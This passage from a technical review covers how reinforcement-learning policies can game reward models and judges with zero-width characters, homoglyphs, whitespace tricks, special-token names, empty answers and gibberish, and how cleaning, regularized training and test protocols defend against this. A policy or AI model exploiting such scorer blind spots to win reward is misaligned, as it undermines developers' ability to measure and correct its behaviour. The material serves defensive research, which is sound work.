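3. Replace look-alike letters.
4. Tidy spaces and line breaks.
5. Make the tokenizer treat the names of special tokens as ordinary text.
6. Tokenize the result once, in the standard way.

### Normalization forms

Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as é and e plus an accent, represent the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalents, such as ¼ and 1/4, are more loosely related and can look different.

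The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two forms that suit this purpose, NFC and NFKC. Both split characters into their parts, put accents in a fixed order, and rejoin the parts where a single code point exists. NFC splits characters only into canonical equivalents, while NFKC also replaces compatibility characters with plainer versions.

| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
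|---|---|---|
| e plus a combining accent | é | é |
| No-break space | unchanged | ordinary space |
| Full-width letter Ａ | unchanged | A |
| 2⁵ | unchanged | 25 |
| 2¼ | unchanged | 21⁄4 |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cyrillic е | unchanged | unchanged |
| Two ordinary spaces | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC can change the meaning of mathematical expressions. It turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25, and it turns 2¼ into 21⁄4, which equals 5.25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to lowercasing, which helps with some tasks but loses information in others.

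NFC is therefore the safer default for a reward model that scores general answers. A developer can add a short table that converts no-break spaces, fixed-width spaces and full-width letters to their ordinary equivalents, which gives most of the benefit of NFKC without changing exponents.

### Invisible characters

Unicode normalization doesn't remove zero-width spaces, so a separate filter has to. The simplest filter deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category. Pajola and Conti found that inserting one zero-width character into each negative word in hateful tweets cut a sentiment tool's median negativity score from 0.35 to zero. Deleting those characters before scoring restored the original distribution of scores.

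*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested cleaning on nine detectors of AI-written text, which, like reward models, reduce a text to one score. Inserting zero-width characters made one detector that relies on token probabilities flag 98.5% of human texts as AI-written. Cleaning brought that down to 1.0%, the rate for unaltered text. It also restored 97% of the altered texts byte for byte, and the other 3% differed only because NFKC normalization had changed characters that were in the originals.

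Unicode's format category does not exactly match the set of characters that are invisible to a reader. It leaves out variation selectors, which choose between versions of a character, and the Hangul filler, which Unicode classes as a letter although it displays as blank. It also includes the Arabic number sign, which is visible. A filter that also deletes the "control" category must exempt tabs and newlines.

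Deleting joiners does the most damage. These invisible characters control how their neighbours connect, and some languages need them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives several examples:

- A Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it.
- The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without a non-joiner.
- The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka becomes unacceptable to readers if software removes its joiner.

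Many emoji also depend on joiners. A family emoji can consist of a man, a woman and a girl with joiners between them, and removing the joiners leaves three separate emoji.

The same document lists where software should keep joiners, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect in a cursive script. The Unicode Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers such as usernames, so a cleaner for ordinary answers needs an extra rule for emoji. The rules also leave some room for hidden edits, because most of the sequences they allow in Tamil look the same with and without the joiner.

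After deleting characters, the cleaner should normalize again. If a zero-width space separates an e from its accent, NFC can't combine them on the first pass. Once the filter has removed the space, a second pass produces é. A useful test of the whole procedure is whether cleaning a text twice gives the same result as cleaning it once.

### Look-alike letters

No Unicode normalization form turns Cyrillic е into Latin e, because Unicode treats them as different letters. Unicode publishes a separate list of look-alike characters, called "confusables", which *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on evaluating transcription software, describes as a tool for detecting security problems. For example, software can detect that one username imitates another by replacing each character in both with a standard look-alike and checking whether the resulting "skeletons" match.

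Skeletons make poor input for a reward model. The confusables list replaces the digit 1 with a lower-case L, so "The café opens at 11" would end in "ll". The list also conflicts with NFKC on some characters, which the blogger paultendo documents in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into s, while the confusables list turns it into f.

A shorter table works better. Shill and Nandi compared the full list, which has 1,861 mappings to basic Latin characters, with a table of 47 they chose to match the attack.

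| | Table of 47 | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection of AI text with homoglyphs, relative to clean text | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Unaltered texts changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list removed far more homoglyphs than the short table, but it did not restore detection any better and damaged five times as many ordinary texts. Both tests used English. More than half of the short table's entries are Cyrillic letters, so applying it to Russian would replace some letters in almost every word with Latin ones.

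A cleaner can avoid this by replacing letters only in words that mix scripts. For each character, Unicode lists the scripts that use it, and a word is mixed if no script appears in every character's list. This rule flags "Ninе" with a Cyrillic е but leaves ordinary Russian words alone. It misses words made entirely of look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic imitation of "scope". It also flags legitimate mixtures such as kΩ, the symbol for kilohms, so finding a mixed word justifies consulting the table but not rejecting the answer.

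Replacing look-alike characters in code can hide a real fault, such as a Cyrillic letter in one use of a variable name, so any tests should run on the original program.

### Spaces and line breaks

Normalization does not change doubled spaces, because an ordinary space is already in its standard form. Shill and Nandi added extra spaces between words, then collapsed each run of spaces into a single space. This returned detection to 90–100% of its normal level for all nine AI-text detectors. Without the collapsing step, at least one detector caught none of the altered AI texts.

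Collapsing each run of spaces to a single space breaks Python code with nested blocks. In a loop that contains an if statement, the if line might start with four spaces and the line under it with eight. After collapsing, both start with one, and Python rejects the program because nothing is indented under the if. If the cleaner also collapses newlines, the whole program ends up on one line.

Markdown, the plain-text format that most chatbots use for headings and lists, relies on whitespace. Blank lines separate paragraphs, indentation nests one list inside another, and two spaces at the end of a line force a line break. If cleaning collapsed all of this whitespace into single spaces, a reward model couldn't tell a well-organized answer from a solid block of words.

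A more careful rule leaves code blocks and indentation unchanged. Elsewhere, it collapses runs of spaces within a line, reduces three or more newlines to two, and removes whitespace at the end of the answer. Removing that final whitespace stops a trailing newline from changing the token that a scalar reward model uses to compute its score.

Even aggressive whitespace collapsing misses single misplaced spaces. It would leave the space before the full stop in "Dolphin and shark ." and a space inserted in the middle of a word, one of the edits that Gröndahl and colleagues used against hate-speech detectors. They also deleted the spaces between words, which no whitespace rule can restore.

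### Special tokens and the final tokenization

If an answer spells out the name of a special token, re-encoding can turn the name into the token itself. Some tokenizers have a setting to treat such names as ordinary characters. The setting should apply to the answer but not to the template, whose markers need to remain special tokens. Software can tokenize the two separately and join the results.

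Escaping has to come after the other cleaning steps, because they can create a special token's name. Suppose an answer contains the name with full-width brackets, or with a zero-width space in the middle. An early check would miss it, and the cleaner would then convert the brackets or delete the space, producing the exact name. Escaping can't protect a template that marks speakers with plain words such as "Human" and "Assistant", since an answer can contain those words too.

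Finally, the reward model's tokenizer encodes the cleaned string. This removes unusual splits, such as "T" and "he" for "The", but not characters that the earlier steps missed. The trainer should still update the policy on the tokens the policy sampled, not on the cleaned ones.

### Cleaning the preference data as well

Developers can clean the text that a reward model learns from, the text it scores, or both. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations, including no cleaning, on a detector of AI-written text. In each case, they set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, then measured how much AI text it caught on a benchmark that includes 12 kinds of altered text.

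| Training text | Scored text | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.57% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.48% |

Training a detector on cleaned text and scoring raw text was the worst combination. That detector caught 11.05% of AI texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces, because its training data contained neither. The best combination caught 96.98% of both, the same as for unaltered text.

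The order of the other three is less certain. Each result comes from one training run, and three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 10.68 points. Cleaning also turned about 35% of the benchmark's training texts into duplicates, which the researchers removed, so the detectors trained on cleaned text had fewer examples.

Training on raw text and scoring cleaned text worked here because the training data already included plenty of clean text. It would work less well if the cleaner often changed ordinary answers. If the cleaner turned 2⁵ into 25, a reward model trained on preference pairs containing 2⁵ would treat the result as a mistake. Similarly, a model trained on indented Python would be scoring code unlike its training data if the cleaner collapsed the indentation. Using the same cleaning rules in training and scoring avoids this mismatch, but the information the cleaner removes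 is still lost.

The cleaning rules also need to stay the same over time. Unicode guarantees that future versions won't change the normalized form of existing characters, but the confusables list can change. Updating that list might change a reward model's scores even if its weights stay the same. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on weak points between the stages of language-model systems, recommends logging every character that cleaning removes and testing that different tokenizers handle invisible characters alike.

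Standard data preparation does not replace this cleaning step. Li and colleagues tested six pipelines, and only the one built for the Pile dataset removed any invisible characters. It removed just seven of 130.

### What the policy learns when only the reward model gets clean text

After cleaning, an answer gets the same reward with or without a zero-width space. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty therefore adds the character to a given answer as often as the reference model did. Such a character can still become more common overall if it tends to appear alongside something that is rewarded. For example, a policy might have learned no-break spaces and a polished style from the same web articles, so training that rewards the style would also make the spaces more common.

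Developers using GPT-5 complained that its answers contained narrow no-break spaces, which made the text look compressed. Some added instructions to their prompts to prevent them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a reward model contributed to the problem.

To discourage such characters, a developer can subtract a penalty c from the reward whenever the cleaner finds one. The penalty multiplies the odds of an answer with the character, relative to the same answer without it, by e^(−c/β). The table shows the effect at β = 0.05 on a character that initially appears in 1% of responses, assuming it is equally common in good and bad answers.

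| Penalty c | Odds multiplied by | Final share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14% |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.007% |

A penalty without cleaning is less reliable because it has to outweigh any bonus from the reward model. If the reward model adds 0.405 to answers with the character, a penalty of 0.25 still leaves a net gain of 0.155 for using it. Cleaning removes the bonus, so even a small penalty discourages the character.

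The penalty should apply to far fewer characters than the cleaner changes. If every change triggered the penalty, it would have applied to 3% of unaltered texts with Shill and Nandi's short table and 15% with the full confusables list. A policy could also learn to avoid exponents, emoji or correct Persian spelling.

Rejecting an answer outright is a harsher penalty. If the trainer gives a response 0 because of a stray character while the rest of its group gets 1, GRPO makes every token in that response less likely, even if the solution is correct. If the trainer discards the response instead, the policy gets no signal to avoid the character.

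Developers can also reduce the problem by cleaning the text used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning. A policy that rarely produces such characters at the start has less to unlearn. Even a little uncleaned text can matter, since Li and colleagues' models picked up hidden sequences from only 40 documents, 4% of a collection. No work discussed here compares cleaning, penalties and rejection in a reinforcement learning run, so the best combination is unknown.

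### Visible symbols and gibberish

Cleaning turns an answer made only of spaces, newlines or zero-width characters into an empty string, which software can mark as wrong without using a judge. But it does not change an answer that is a single brace, a colon or "Thought process:". It also would not remove the ordinary words and programming terms in the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) shows the same divide in attacks on a model that chooses between listed options. A text cleaner reduced the success rate of Unicode tricks from 36.2% to 2.3%, but the rate for visible decoys stayed at about 13%, and the rate for attacks that flooded the input with text rose from 27.5% to 32.7%. The cleaner's developer knew which tricks to expect. An earlier cleaner, written without that knowledge, only reduced the success rate of Unicode tricks to 25.2%. A policy in training may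 likewise learn to use characters that the developer didn't think to list.

Paraphrasing every answer before scoring it would remove more. It erased all the hidden sequences in Li and colleagues' tests, and it would also rewrite odd wording. But Shill and Nandi found that it also removes useful information. When they scored five paraphrases of each text instead of the original, the chance that a detector ranked an AI text above a human one fell from 95% to 81%. A reward model that scored paraphrases would partly be scoring the paraphraser's writing, and a policy could no longer earn reward for improving its own writing.

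## Training and testing reward models for insensitivity to formatting

Developers can also train the reward model on paraphrases and then score the policy's answers exactly as written. This training might make the reward model less sensitive to edits that no cleaning rule covers, but it does not provide the guarantee that cleaning does.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues started from responses with numerical ratings. For each response y with rating s, they had Llama-3-70B write a paraphrase ỹ, then trained a reward model to minimize the average of

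(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))².

The rating term pulls the score towards s, and the paraphrase term penalizes any difference between the two scores. Wu and colleagues set α to 10. A model that gave every response the same score would incur no paraphrase penalty, so only the rating term trains the model to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

They compared this with plain data augmentation, which gives the paraphrase the same rating as the original:

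(RM(x, y) − s)² + (RM(x, ỹ) − s)².

Augmentation also discourages a difference between the scores, but more weakly. If m is the average of the two scores and d is their difference, the augmentation loss equals 2(m − s)² + d²/2, so d² has a weight of 1/2, compared with 10 in the regularized loss.

The table shows ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered versions in reWordBench.

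| Section | Standard training | Data augmentation | Paraphrase regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, the regularizer cut the accuracy drop from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on altered pairs rose by 3.6 points to 57.7%, still not far above guessing. On Safety, the regularized model was less accurate than the standard one even on altered text. Wu and colleagues regard accuracy on altered text as the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted to quirks of the original benchmark.

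The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop caused by paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), but the average drop from all other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. These averages combine spaces and homoglyphs with ciphers, typos and irrelevant text, so they don't show how much the regularizer helped with any one type of edit. None of the edits inserts an invisible character.

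Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. A language model judge preferred the regularized model's choice over the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Fine-tuning a policy on the chosen responses gave a similar advantage. Both methods select from responses that the starting policy already writes, and these rarely contain the unusual patterns that reinforcement learning could make common.

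Training on paraphrases is also unlikely to make a reward model ignore hidden characters. Consider the reward model that scores a response as q + b·a, where b is its weight on an artifact. The paraphrase penalty acts on b only if the artifact appears in one version and not the other, and Llama-3-70B will rarely add a zero-width space. A developer could instead insert the character into a copy of the response and penalize the difference between the two scores, which makes the penalty αb². Suppose the response with the artifact wins 60% of the comparisons in which only one response has it, and the developer adds one altered copy for each of these comparisons. At α = 10, the fitted weight falls from 0.405 to about 0.005. At β = 0.005, the best policy would then multiply the artifact's odds by about 2.7 instead of 10^35. None of the works discussed here reports training a reward model on hidden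 characters in this way.

### Labelling pairs as ties

A paraphrase can accidentally change the content of an answer. Srivastava and colleagues designed a method called Crome partly to avoid this problem. Crome has Gemini 2.0 Flash identify five qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers so that one quality improves or worsens. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it to ignore everything else, Crome takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

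−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ is zero. A tie has the same effect as two annotators choosing opposite answers. It therefore pulls b towards zero without the random error that comes from counting real choices.

Srivastava and colleagues trained a scalar reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with and without Crome, and rebuilt reWordBench from its published description.

| Test | Standard training | Crome |
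|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training dataset | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Rebuilt reWordBench | 61.5% | 69.8% |

Testing only on new pairs from the training dataset would not have shown the improvement. In further tests, every version trained with ties was more robust than one trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

The rebuilt benchmark includes spaces around punctuation and homoglyphs, but the overall figure again doesn't separate them from other edits. A reward model could also satisfy the ties by giving all off-topic answers the same low score, while still favoring an artifact in answers that address the question. The gains on reWordBench suggest that the model learned more than this, but ties can teach it little about a character that hardly any of the answers contain. Crome also takes a lot of computation, because it initially generates about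 ten times as many rewritten examples as the original dataset has, then filters them.

### Training judges to reject empty answers

To stop judges from accepting blank answers, Zhao and colleagues trained them on examples of answers to reject. They started from 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train a judge. They chose 20,000 of these at random, had GPT-4o-mini answer each question step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical sentence states only that the problem requires finding a mode, a median and an average. They labelled these sentences NO, added them to the original examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined set to produce the Master-RMs.

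The table shows how often three 7-billion-parameter judges accepted empty answers, averaged across Zhao and colleagues' ten empty responses and five datasets. None of the ten responses appeared among the added fragments.

| Judge | Average | Highest single rate | Blank on NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 17.1% |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
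| Master-RM, trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

Training on ordinary graded responses apparently removed most of the errors, though the untrained model also had a different prompt. Adding the fragments mainly fixed the remaining errors on NaturalReasoning and did little harm to normal grading. Agreement with human graders was 0.90 with the fragments and 0.91 without them, and accuracy on a difficult benchmark for verifiers rose from 82.5% to 84.4% when they were added.

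The training fragments were ordinary sentences, yet the Master-RMs generalized to rejecting blanks, punctuation marks and the Japanese word for "solution". But the ten test responses are a small sample of what a policy might try. They include no long gibberish, no false claims that the answer is correct, and no opening brace, the symbol that fooled Qwen3.6-35B. The 32-billion-parameter Master-RM still accepted one of the ten responses on 5.4% of NaturalReasoning questions. This training also doesn't teach a judge to ignore a zero-width space in a real answer, since every added example is a fragment that it should reject.

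### Training on edits that raise the score

Tamber and colleagues penalized only score increases. During training, they made one random edit to each response, such as inserting a character or deleting a word, and added a penalty to the loss:

w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²,

where y′ is the edited response and w sets the strength. An edit that lowers the score costs nothing. This suits reward hacking, because a policy has no reason to repeat an edit that loses reward.

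They tried the same penalty with inserted sentences and with token swaps chosen using the model's gradients. In another version, they trained the model to rank responses correctly after small shifts in its token embeddings. They then searched for character and word edits that would make a rejected response outscore the preferred one. The table gives results for a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B.

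| Training | Searches that succeeded | Average edits (512 for a failed search) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 98 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 128 |
| Embedding shifts | 89.0% | 148 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 163 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 226 |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 256 |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 276 |

Average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was 63.3% with standard training and 62.9% with the combined method.

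Paraphrase training helped far less here than in Wu and colleagues' tests, probably because those tests applied the same kinds of edit to every response, while Tamber and colleagues searched for the edits that worked best. Training on paraphrases may reduce a model's typical reaction without reducing its worst reactions. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores well, so Tamber and colleagues' harder test is more relevant.

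The combined method did help in reinforcement learning. Policies trained with it stayed closer to their starting model. At β = 0.02, a judge preferred their answers in 46.1% of comparisons and those of policies trained with the standard reward model in 39.9%.

Training against one kind of edit often did not protect against another. Training on character and word edits reduced the success rate of inserted sentences only from 2.33% to 1.79%, while training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.03%. Tamber and colleagues do not report testing invisible characters or homoglyphs, and their results give little reason to assume that training on typos would protect against them. The same penalty would work for invisible characters if the training edits included them.

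### Searching for bad answers that score well

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to do the searching. For a response that the target reward model scored above the starting policy's average, the attacking policy earned

r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y),

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is well above 1. The attacker therefore looked for text that the target liked and the other model strongly disliked. Human raters confirmed that 79% to 100% of its attacks fooled three large reward models, depending on the target. Each target had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Missing punctuation is close to a formatting artifact, but any reader would notice it.

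The researchers then added about 1,000 of these attacks to the preference data as rejected responses, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process once. Policies trained with the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding more attacks made the result worse, possibly because the attacks were so alike. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

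This search would probably miss a good answer that contains a zero-width space, because the other reward model would presumably score the answer highly and the search subtracts λ times that score.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself, rather than a trained attacker, to guide a policy's word choices towards good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores. They then retrain the reward model on these mistakes. On average, this made reward models more robust to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. But at each position the search covers only the policy's most likely tokens, which would almost never include a hidden character.

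### Random token splits

Varying how text is split into tokens during training is another way to make a model less sensitive to tokenization. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94.0% correctly, but randomly splitting the words in the questions lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. When the training questions also had random splits, with about one extra split for every ten tokens, accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. A search for the most damaging splits reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 6.1%, while a model trained on random splits still answered 69.6% correctly. The method adds no computation when the model is in use.

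Models also resisted the search better when they trained on an even sample of all possible splits. A simpler method, which splits a token in two and then splits the pieces again, misses some of them. For example, it can't divide "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if the vocabulary has neither "revol" nor "volution".

Questions about letters may exaggerate the benefit, because splitting words into smaller pieces makes letters easier to find but doesn't make it easier to judge the quality of an answer. One model trained on fully random splits was six points more accurate on split questions than on normal ones, and Zheng and colleagues found that unusual splits can help a model count letters.

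A reward model that re-encodes text removes unusual splits of unchanged text before scoring. Training on random splits might still help indirectly, because it exposes the model to more of the word fragments that a zero-width space creates, though not to more examples of the hidden character itself. Steger and colleagues tested only question answering with unchanged text, so neither effect has been measured on a reward score.

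### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and averages their scores, or subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. Bukharin and colleagues write that earlier work found ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose a hidden character adds 0.2 to every model's score, plus an amount that varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging nine models reduces that standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the shared 0.2 unchanged. Penalizing disagreement doesn't reduce the shared error, because it is the same in every model. Reward models trained on the same preference pairs learn the same accidental correlations, and models with the same tokenizer receive the same altered tokens. Models that differ only in their random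 seed therefore share both problems.

Disagreement is also a poor predictor of quality for normal responses. Bukharin and colleagues measured quality with a stronger reward model and found that its correlation with disagreement was −0.05 for normal responses and −0.70 for responses from their attacker. Strong disagreement can therefore reveal gibberish, but a small bonus for a hidden character would not stand out from normal differences.

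### Fuzzing the scorer before training

Fuzzing means running a program on many unusual inputs to find faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to reward programs with fixed rules. Ray gave the same generated answers to a checker with a deliberate bug and to a stricter one, and looked for answers that only the buggy checker accepted. The buggy mathematics checker accepted 83% of wrong answers, mostly because it accepted the correct number anywhere in the text. A simple search using only the reward as feedback found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

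A low error rate can be misleading when a checker fails to read many of its inputs. In a test of existing tools, one mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and could read 90% of the answers. A stricter one accepted no wrong answers but could read only 76%. A tool for checking structured data rejected all 80 bad inputs because it couldn't read any of them.

Comparing a learned reward model's scores for an unedited answer and the same answer with a formatting artifact added shows whether the model is sensitive to that artifact. The correct change in score is zero, so this test works even though there is no stricter version of the model to compare it with.

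### A test protocol

The following procedure needs only the ability to score text.

1. **Edit one response at a time.** Take at least 400 ordinary responses and leave the prompts alone. Test hidden characters, homoglyphs, doubled spaces and trailing newlines separately, and leave out code in which the edit would matter.
2. **Compare the shift with the normal gap.** Report the average shift as a share of the typical gap between better and worse answers, along with the share of edits that raised the score.
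3. **Set the tolerance from β.** An artifact that starts in 1% of responses stays below 2% only if its bonus is less than about 0.7β, or 0.035 at β = 0.05. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 400 responses measure the average to within about 0.01. With no KL penalty, no positive bonus is safe.
4. **Search for the worst edits.** Combine the edits that raised the score and test the combinations. Then retest the best ones on new responses. Among 200 edits with no real effect, the best would appear to add about 0.027 by chance.
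5. **Test empty answers and gibberish separately.** Include blanks, single symbols, opening phrases, random tokens and repeated strings. A judge should accept none of them, and a scalar reward model should score each one below real attempts at the same prompt.

Passing these tests doesn't rule out an exploit that the search missed, so the developer has to keep monitoring during training. At each checkpoint, the developer can count rare characters, doubled spaces, blank lines and trailing newlines in a fixed number of responses, and score those responses before and after cleaning the text. The difference between the two scores should stay close to its value at the start of training.

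An independent scorer can catch blank answers and gibberish. It should have a different base model, tokenizer and set of preference data from the reward model. To put the two scorers on the same scale, the developer can subtract each one's average score for the starting policy from its scores and divide by its standard deviation for that policy. If the training reward then rises by two units while the independent score rises by 0.3, someone should read the responses. The independent scorer won't catch a hidden character in a good answer, so a rising character count needs its own alarm. When an alarm goes off, the developer can retrain the reward model on pairs of affected responses and their cleaned copies, with a penalty on the difference between their scores.
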